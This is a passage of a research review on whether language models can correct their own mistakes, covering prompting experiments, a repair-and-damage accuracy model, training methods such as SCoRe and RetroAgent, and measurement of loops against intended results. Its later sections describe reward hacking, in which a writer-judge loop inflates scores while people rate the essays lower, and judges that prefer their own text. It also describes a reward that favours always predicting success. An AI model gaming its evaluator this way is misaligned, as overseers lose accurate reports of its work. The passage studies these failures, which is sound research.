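| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

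Every score rose when the experiment used labels, and none rose otherwise. As in Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment, the labels keep the score from falling. They also make guessing more effective, because a model that learns its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong can improve its chances just by choosing another option.

The prompt's wording partly explains GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some. More neutral wording reduced the harm. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in their sample of 200. None of the wordings they tried improved accuracy.

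Revision also takes several calls to the model, and those calls could instead be used to produce independent answers. On GSM8K, a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 82.5% when Huang and colleagues took the majority vote of three answers. One round of self-correction also takes three calls, but it had lowered the score.

SELF-REFINE didn't use labels, but its first prompts could leave requirements unclear. In constrained generation, the model has to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not make clear that all of them had to appear, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues found that revision raised the share of concepts GPT-3.5 included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% without revision. Revising those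 drafts with the original feedback prompt lowered the share to 75.1%. Much of the apparent self-correction had come from the feedback prompt supplying a requirement that the first prompt left unclear.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found similar problems elsewhere. In experiments on removing harmful content, for example, the first prompt often did not ask for a harmless answer. Revision may still be useful in such cases, but an experiment can show that a model improves on its best effort only if the first prompt is as good as the one used for revision. Kamoi and colleagues found no major work that met this standard and showed a gain from a model's own prompted feedback, except on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check.

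### When revision raises accuracy

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct before revision. The repair rate $c$ is the share of wrong answers that revision makes correct, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. After one round, the correct answers are those that were correct and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)c$$

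Suppose that a model starts with 80 correct answers out of 100, repairs 20% of its wrong answers and damages 10% of its correct ones. It repairs 4 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 correct ones, so accuracy falls to 76%:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

The model is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a correct one, but its accuracy still falls because it starts with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones. Revision improves accuracy only if $(1-a)c > ad$, where $a$ is the initial accuracy, $c$ is the probability of repairing a wrong answer, and $d$ is the probability of damaging a correct one. With a repair rate of 20%, the damage rate must be below 5% at 80% initial accuracy and below about 1% at 95%.

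If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, that is, when $(1-a)c = ad$. Solving for $a$ gives the level at which it settles:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+d}, \qquad a_t = a^* + (1-c-d)^t\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

In the example, $a^*$ is two-thirds. Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, 73.2% and 71.2%, and continues towards 66.7%. A model with the same rates that began at 50% would rise to 55% in the first round and approach the same limit, because $a^*$ doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. With correct-answer labels, $d$ is zero, so $a^*$ is 100% for any repair rate above zero, and almost any model would appear highly accurate after enough rounds.

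In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula and tested it on eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They estimated the rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured scores. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the model's accuracy still settled at about the same level.

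The assumption of constant rates suited their method, which asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. In SELF-REFINE, the model also sees its earlier drafts and feedback, which could change the rates from round to round. The repair rate could also fall if the model fixes its easy mistakes first. In one of Huang and colleagues' GSM8K tests, GPT-4-Turbo's score went from 91.5% to 88.0% and then to 90.0%. Constant rates could produce those scores only if the repair rate were above 100%, which is impossible. With 200 questions, chance could explain the mismatch, but a forecast for many rounds needs more than one round of data.

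A newer paper, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), reports the changes in both directions, so we can calculate the two rates. Models answered once and then revised once without outside feedback. SAT problems require a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, tests expert knowledge. The last column assumes that the rates stay constant over further rounds, which Stav and colleagues did not test.

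| Model and benchmark | First answer | Repair rate | Damage rate | After revision | Would settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open-ended | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple-choice | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 42.8% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |
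| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple-choice | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple-choice | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% | 22% |

On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than DeepSeek V3.1 did, but its accuracy fell slightly because it also made so many correct answers wrong. It made no correct answers wrong on SAT, which suggests that this is not a fixed tendency of the model.

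The last row shows most clearly why self-correction shouldn't be judged by the change in score alone. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points on HLE even though it replaced 63% of its correct answers with wrong ones. Its score could still rise because its initial accuracy was so low that it had few correct answers to lose. If the questions had five options each, guessing at random would have scored 20%, so the gain doesn't show that the model recognised its mistakes.

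### Judging compared with producing

The case for self-correction rests on the idea that it is easier to recognise an error than to avoid making it. For a model that revises only the answers it suspects, both rates can be split into a judging part and a producing part:

$$c = s \times r, \qquad d = f \times b$$

Here $s$ is the share of wrong answers that the model suspects, and $r$ is the share of those that it then corrects. $f$ is the share of correct answers that it suspects, and $b$ is the share of those that it then replaces with wrong ones. A model that judges well has a high $s$ and a low $f$.

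SAT is a clear case in which checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding values that satisfy a long formula can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the formula. Kamoi and colleagues give simpler examples, such as writing a sentence that contains five given words. They also include tasks whose answers can be checked in parts. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing a complete and correct list. For many everyday tasks, checking is not much easier. To judge whether a legal argument or a long calculation is right, the model may have to redo most of the work, with the same gaps in its knowledge.

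The results within BBEH fit this account. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each subtask was to verify and how much reasoning it required. The average gain from revision was larger on subtasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those rated as requiring more reasoning (0.54). Revision usually failed to improve scores, or lowered them, on subtasks rated low on both, such as recommending films.

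Models are often better at correcting reasoning errors than at finding them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) reports that models did poorly at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it when told where it was. A small classifier trained on other kinds of tasks located mistakes better than a large model prompted to look for them.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the same difference on newer models. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and each comes with a checklist of about ten requirements. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. In self-refinement, a model could revise its answer over five turns or stop earlier, but it was not told what was missing. In guided refinement, it was told which requirements its last answer had failed to meet.

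Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over the five turns, and the other commercial reasoning models changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The models could revise their answers when told what to change.

That difference overstates how much trouble models have finding faults. Lee and colleagues drew most of the checklists from reference answers, so an unmet requirement can contain part of the solution. A model that reads "the answer should discuss this exception" learns that the exception exists, as well as that its answer left it out. The comparison therefore gives an upper limit on what better fault-finding alone could add.

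### Errors that a model corrects only when someone else makes them

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by giving models the same error in two places. In the external condition, the error appeared in a message from the user. In the internal condition, Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. In one example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but ended its reply without a correction when the statement was in its own reply.

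The blind spot is the share of the model's external performance that disappears in the internal condition:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A value of 0% means that where the error appears makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Tsui found values of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models. The tests included errors in longer mathematical solutions and in arithmetic so simple that the models probably knew the correct answers.

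Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With this prompt, DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 90.2% of the errors in its own replies, up from 56.7%, so the knowledge needed to correct them was already available to it. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, recovered from 90.8% without the prompt. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data in which most example answers contain no mistakes and almost none show a writer noticing an error and correcting it. Training on such corrections can raise the repair rate, as the next section discusses.

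Tsui also looked for a cause in the internal states of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The average difference in these states between the two conditions was similar across the sets of errors. Shifting the states towards the external condition made the models correct more errors in their own replies, which is good evidence that an error's placement itself affects whether they correct it. Adding "Wait" also increased correction but produced little of this shift, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

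The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it does not mean that models miss two-thirds of the errors they could fix in normal use. When he presented the models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have had it and failed to use it.

The experiment also differs from SELF-REFINE in that nobody asks the model to check anything in the internal condition, so it has to interrupt its own reply to make a correction. SELF-REFINE puts the draft back into the input with a request for feedback, which resembles Tsui's external condition. The blind spot therefore explains why models carry on after a mistake better than it explains why Huang and colleagues' explicit requests to review an answer did not help. Tsui's design also can't separate the effect of who made the error from the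 effect of where it appears in the conversation, because both change together.

### Reasoning models and the 2023 verdict

Reasoning models learn to write out long working before they answer, and they often check and revise along the way. This makes the older experiments harder to interpret, because some self-correction has already happened before the "first answer" appears. Tsui found small or negative blind spots in most of these models. One exception was a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which had a blind spot of 49% on the simplest errors.

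Much of the checking that reasoning models do has little effect on the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what these models wrote after their first candidate answer. Most of these later reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models reflected more on easy problems than on difficult ones. A low correction rate is partly to be expected when the first candidate is usually right, and this count excludes checks made before the first candidate. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, whether or not they were reasoning models. Harder questions may have caused both the length and the errors.

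Later papers sometimes repeat the 2023 conclusion without retesting it. *AhaPro* (2026), for example, describes intrinsic self-correction as unreliable and cites Huang and colleagues' result, which does not cover later models. The newer experiments support only part of that conclusion. Accuracy no longer usually drops. On RefineBench most models' scores barely changed, and in Stav and colleagues' tests Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved slightly on BBEH and went from 97% to 100% on SAT. But Huang and colleagues' explanation for the earlier drops, that models cannot reliably judge their own reasoning, still fits the results on tasks that are hard to check.

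Optimists can point out that Stav and colleagues found significant gains on every benchmark when they combined the five models, without labels or outside feedback. Some of the SAT gains are also hard to attribute to a lucky second try. Mistral Large solved 34.6% of the problems at first, then repaired about half of the rest. Fresh attempts would probably have solved less than 34.6% of those, because the problems a model misses tend to be harder than average. Lee and colleagues also saw gains outside puzzles, for Claude Sonnet 4 on the AIME mathematics competition and for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on legal questions. On this view, self-criticism failed in 2023 because the models were weaker and the tasks gave them little they could check on a second look.

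Sceptics can argue that the largest gains come on tasks where the model's judgement is least needed. A short program can check a SAT solution perfectly, which would also show when to stop revising. Without such a check, a model may revise its answer whether or not it needs changing. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. A model's approval of its own answer is no more reliable than its decision to revise, since a model that misses an error may also give the answer a high score. This problem comes up again in the experiments on inflated self-scores. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) calls this kind of feedback brittle and suited mainly to large models, and proposes having the model work out a general description of the task before it revises.

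The evidence that self-criticism helps is still weakest on whether it is the best use of the extra model calls. Stav and colleagues compared one answer with an answer that had taken two or three calls to produce, and they did not test voting or other uses of those calls. In 2023, a vote among three independent answers beat a round of self-criticism by about 7 points on GSM8K. The newer results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5 would gain more from rereading their first answers or from starting again without seeing them.

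## Training experiments that teach models to use reflection

Tsui traced the self-correction blind spot to training data that contain few corrections. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to imitate examples of corrections, each with a wrong answer followed by a right one, but the model learned little about correcting its own mistakes. They got better results from reinforcement learning with a reward for improving on the first answer.

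### Why imitating corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a set of hard school mathematics problems, and then revise each answer. They told the model only that there might be an error. From these attempts they built two kinds of training set. STaR kept only the attempts in which the model corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with correct answers to the same problem. Fine-tuning then adjusted the model's weights to make such sequences more likely.

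The table shows the results on 500 test problems, along with those of SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed in response. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR plus correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
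| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT plus correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

STaR's examples all began with a wrong answer, so the model never saw a correct answer left alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore added examples in which both answers were correct. This prevented most changes from right to wrong, but it also prevented most changes from wrong to right, and with Pair-SFT there were no changes of either kind. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer with trivial edits or none.

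The other problem is that the training set contains errors the model made before training, and its errors change as it trains. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first answers but worse at correcting its new ones. The same difference appeared in a coding experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pair-SFT raised the model's success rate at repairing faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

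Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it does not prevent the trivial edits. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting its first answers or by getting them right and repeating them. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both answers improved, but the second improved no more than the first.

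### A reward for improvement

SCoRe makes repetition less profitable in two stages. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if the first and second answers are correct and 0 otherwise. The first stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_2 - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's first answers to problem $x$ have moved from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Since the first answer has to stay about as good as before, the model can increase its reward only by improving the second.

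The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$r_2' = r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for leaving a correct answer alone, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −2 for making a correct answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of $\alpha$ above 1. If we add the reward for the first answer, two correct answers earn 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1+\alpha$, which is more and could encourage worse first answers. First answers were 60.0% correct both with and without the bonus, so training with it did not make them worse.

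SCoRe's headline gain of 15.6 points on MATH is measured against a base model that lost 11.2 points by revising its answers, whereas the trained model gained 4.4. Compared with keeping the base model's first answer, SCoRe gained 11.8 points, of which 7.4 came from better first answers. The model mainly learned to stop spoiling correct answers. Using the previous section's measures, damage fell from 30% to about 2% of correct answers, while repairs rose from about 10% to 14.5% of wrong ones.

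Revision contributed more on HumanEval. Before training, revising its programs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7%. After training on MBPP's programming problems, revision raised it from 52.4% to 64.6%. First answers did not improve, so the whole gain came from better revision.

Both stages contributed to the gain from revision. On MATH, the gain was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage, and 2.6 without the bonus. Training on single answers produced the best first answers, at 61.8%, but revision lowered the score to 59.4%.

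These experiments also compared revision with voting, the alternative that had beaten self-criticism in 2023. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 independent solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. So after suitable training, using some of the extra calls for revision can work better than using them all for independent solutions, at least for one round of revision. Kumar and colleagues did not train the model to revise more than once.

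### Agents that learn from their reflections

Reflection can also help in training without the agent learning to reflect. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a second model try to repair an agent's failed attempts using the environment's feedback, then fine-tuned the agent on the successful repairs and its own successes. In ALFWorld, Llama 2 7B completed 8.9% of tasks before training, 37.3% after training on its own successes, and 51.4% when the repaired attempts were included. On HotPotQA, with Llama 2 13B, the repairs added only 2 points. The second model is not used after training. Imitation probably works better here because the agent copies successful attempts and doesn't have to learn how to correct failed ones.

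Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trained the agent and its reflections together. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and writes a lesson for its memory. In the version that trains the reflections, their reward is

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = R_{\text{task}} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction} = \text{outcome}]$$

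The last factor is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then makes the whole reflection more likely, including the lesson, although the reward doesn't measure whether the lesson is useful. If a failed attempt has a task reward of zero, correctly predicting failure also gets zero reward, so the best strategy is always to predict success. Zhang and colleagues report that the reflections became more accurate later in training, but predictions of success would also have become more accurate as the agent succeeded more often.

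The agent receives a separate reward for estimated progress, $\max(0, \phi - \Phi)$, where $\phi$ is the estimated share of the task completed and $\Phi$ is the agent's best average success rate on that task so far. Suppose the task is to buy a particular product, and the agent's best average success rate is 25%. If it now finds the product but fails to buy it, and estimates that the task is 60% complete, it receives 0.35. Without this reward, the attempt would count the same as one that made no progress.

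The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that one wrong push can make unsolvable. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that reinforces attempts that score better than others at the same task, and GiGPO refines it.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 42.7% | 28.8% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
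| GRPO | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| RetroAgent, prompted reflections | 91.7% | 78.9% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| RetroAgent, trained reflections | 95.6% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |

Training made a far larger difference than Reflexion's notes, but reflection accounts for only part of RetroAgent's lead over GRPO, which is 15.4 points on WebShop. RetroAgent also discounts rewards over the steps of an attempt, and this change alone raised GRPO's score from 66.9% to 74.7%, leaving 7.6 points for everything else. Turning off the reward for reflections lowered RetroAgent's score from 82.3% to 75.8%, so 6.5 of those 7.6 points depended on training the reflections. That result may not carry over to other models. On Sokoban, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.5% with trained reflections and 39.1% with prompted ones, which were based on the outcome and a contrasting attempt.

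RetroAgent also kept much of what it had learned when Zhang and colleagues removed its memory. Its WebShop score fell from 82.3% to 77.1%, still well above GRPO's. As with Reflexion, allowing retries removed much of the advantage. With three attempts, RetroAgent solved 99.0% of the tasks and GRPO solved 97.1%.

### Practice with faulty tools

In most training environments, tools work as intended. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to recover when tools fail. They built 557 simulated services with databases and made the tools return failures modelled on 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted tasks in these services, and another model extracted 1,170 recovery rules by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.

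Dong and colleagues then turned these rules into training examples for Qwen3-8B. In some examples, the model restarted just before its first mistake with the relevant rule in its input. In others, it restarted the whole task with the rule, or a simulated user gave the correction in ordinary words. A program kept only the continuations that completed the task. The researchers then deleted the rule from the stored input but kept the user's message, so the model had to learn to recover without seeing the rule.

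Reinforcement learning followed, partly with faulty tools. The agent was rewarded for completing the task, with no separate reward for its reflections. To identify which decisions mattered, the same model scored the agent's output again with the recovery rules added to its input. Training reinforced a token more strongly where the rules made it more likely. This gives feedback on individual choices rather than only a pass or fail for the entire attempt.

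Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6% across five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2% for Qwen3-8B before training and 44.7% for the same model with Reflexion. Agent-World is a fairer comparison for measuring the value of reflection, because it trains in similar simulated services but without lessons from failures. It averaged 53.6%, 5 points below Agent-Reflex.

The agent remained sensitive to faults. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, tool errors lowered its score from 62.1% to 38.4%, so it kept about 62% of its fault-free score. Qwen3-8B kept 54% before training, and GPT-5.2 kept 75%. Much of the improvement under faults therefore came from better general performance. Removing any one kind of training example lowered the average score under tool and user disturbances on this benchmark from 45.9% to between 41.3% and 43.0%. Removing the restarts just before a mistake caused the largest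 drop. On a second benchmark with such disturbances, NoisyAgent, which trains in faulty environments without recovery rules, scored 14.2%, slightly higher than Agent-Reflex at 12.3%.

### Revision inside the reasoning

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 came from a simpler kind of training, which has no separate second attempt and no reward for revising. The model writes several long solutions to a problem, and a program checks only their final answers. In GRPO, solution $i$ with reward $R_i$ then receives the score

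$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the solutions to that problem. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If solutions that contain a passage such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate" end in correct answers more often than the others, such passages become more common. Researchers call these passages "aha moments".

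But a model can earn this reward, too, by getting its first answer right, and training seems to improve mostly the first answer. *First Try Matters* compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflections rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kumar and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they trained on two attempts without a bonus.

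In the eight reasoning models that *First Try Matters* covers, reflections after the first candidate answer rarely changed it. They took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That is a small gain for so many tokens, but it matters more when accuracy is already high. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so letting it continue removed about a fifth of its errors.

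The same experiments suggest that examples of correction may not be enough to teach models to correct themselves. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions, and varied the share that included a successful correction from 0% to 100%. Raising that share did not make the models more likely to correct a wrong answer. Training on solutions with more reflection of any kind raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved. The researchers suggest that seeing several approaches to the same problem helps a model solve new problems.

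d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for aha moments as they developed. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and sampled solutions throughout. Among more than a million solutions, about 6.3% contained a change of approach. These changes did not become more common with training, and solutions that contained them were usually less accurate. Hard problems could cause both the change and the error, so this doesn't prove that changing course does harm. The models were also small and learned little: the smallest went from 31% to 35% in mathematics.

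Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than waiting for them to do so. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Telling the model to reconsider when its uncertainty was high raised accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems by 8.4 points. Training had not taught these models to check their work when they were uncertain.

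Larger models of 2026 correct themselves more often than that, at least on some tasks. *AhaPro* tested eleven of them on rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of words stand for a phrase, and found that all eleven did better on the last answers in their visible reasoning than on the first.

| Model | First answer | Final answer | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
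| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 15.9% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 42.8% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 58.4% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | 11.8% | 5.3% |

Each row covers only the puzzles for which both answers were available, so the rows are not a fair ranking. The visible reasoning also ranges from about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19,200 for Kimi K3. A record as short as GPT-5.6 Sol's probably omits most of what the model did before its "first" answer.

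When models explicitly noticed a conflict between their answer and the evidence, they made no effective revision afterwards in 33% to 67% of solutions, depending on the model. Models also dropped better interpretations they had already found, as Doubao 2.1 Pro did in 653 of 1,084 cases. A test that checks only whether a model can find the right idea would not detect these failures.

### Dependence on a checker

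Prompting a model to revise does not change how well it tends to revise. SCoRe used training to change that tendency, and RetroAgent and Agent-Reflex let agents retain some of the benefit of past failures without a stored note. Training on an agent's own attempts can also weaken its safety behaviour, as a later section discusses.

All of these methods needed a reliable check during training, such as an answer key, a set of tests, or a program that detected whether the agent had completed its task. After training, SCoRe's model can revise its answers without such a check, but Kumar and colleagues tested it on the same kinds of problem it had trained on. Agent-Reflex was tested more widely, though on tasks with a definite result. For an essay or a research plan, the reward would have to come from people or another model, and training could reinforce their mistakes.

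Some evidence suggests that reasoning models' habit of checking does not carry over to open-ended work. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models write or find new questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. Reflection improved every model's results, but in 85% of 567 attempts the revised work failed in the same way as the original, and reasoning models did no better than the others. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini restated the rule against copying while choosing a question that broke it.

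## Experiments that compare the loop's score with the intended result

The training methods in the previous section all depended on a reliable check, but many loops have a weaker one, such as a model's opinion of an essay or a few dozen tests for a large program. An agent may then raise its score without getting closer to the intended result, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Experiments can detect this by measuring the intended result separately and keeping that measurement out of the loop.

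### Why choosing the best score favours errors

Suppose an agent produces ten candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' true quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. Each score is the true quality plus a normally distributed random error that is independent of quality, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The winner's score will average about 71.8, but its true quality will average only about 60.9, so on average half of its apparent 21.8-point lead over the average candidate is error.

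This happens because a candidate can reach the top by being good or by being lucky with the judge, and the winner is usually some of each. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula. For true quality $q$ with variance $\sigma_q^2$, error with variance $\sigma_e^2$, and score $s$, the expected quality of a candidate is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \bar q + (s - \bar s)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

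where $\bar q$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. With equal variances, the fraction is one-half.

Choosing by score still helped in this example, because 60.9 is better than 50. With 100 candidates, the winner's score would average 85.5 and its quality 67.7, so the score would overstate quality by more than before, but quality would also be higher. If independent normal error were the only problem, higher scores would always mean better answers on average. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

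More search makes answers worse when the judge's scoring errors mostly favor bad answers that the search can find. Suppose one candidate in 100 uses a trick that always gets the top score and produces a useless answer. The chance that at least one candidate uses the trick is about 10% with ten candidates and 63% with 100. A revision loop may find the trick sooner than random sampling would, because the judge's comments show the writer what earns a higher score.

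Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that choosing among random draws with noisy feedback is a good model of optimising against a trained scoring model. They trained small scoring models on comparisons labelled by a much larger one, which they treated as the measure of true quality. The gain in quality grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ measures how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the original. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles this limit and raises the achievable gain in quality by about 40%.

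### An essay writer and its judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a loop that did not change the model's weights. The loop started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both judge and writer, with separate instructions for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it. Both roles used the same written criteria: grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

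The reference ratings came from 23 people with a humanities background, who used the same criteria. Three of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so they could not reward a revision just for coming later.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores and people's ratings were close at first. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while people rated the last versions lower than earlier ones. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both kept rising. For one essay about leading a school speaking team, the judge asked for deeper reflection, and the writer added two general sentences about trust and motivation. The judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 9. The writer then returned what appears to be the same text, and the judge lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7.

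Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and judge could each see. When both saw the same number, there was a gap between the judge's scores and people's ratings, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Whether the writer and judge see the same history therefore seems to matter more than how long that history is.

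Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that revision moves the essay towards text that both overrate. Another of their results is evidence that this is not the whole explanation. When the same model judged each essay without the conversation, its scores stayed close to people's ratings. If the text itself exploited the model's blind spots, these scores should have been too high as well. The judge inside the loop may have given higher scores simply because the writer had followed its advice.

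GPT-4's scores were also too high, but people's ratings of its later essays rose, so the two did not move in opposite directions. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Models that overrate their own writing

A judge may also favour text because it wrote it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this self-preference in six models over ten rounds of refinement. Its translation tasks used languages such as Yoruba and Igbo, on which the models had room to improve. The loop kept a revision only if the model that wrote it also gave it a better score than the previous version.

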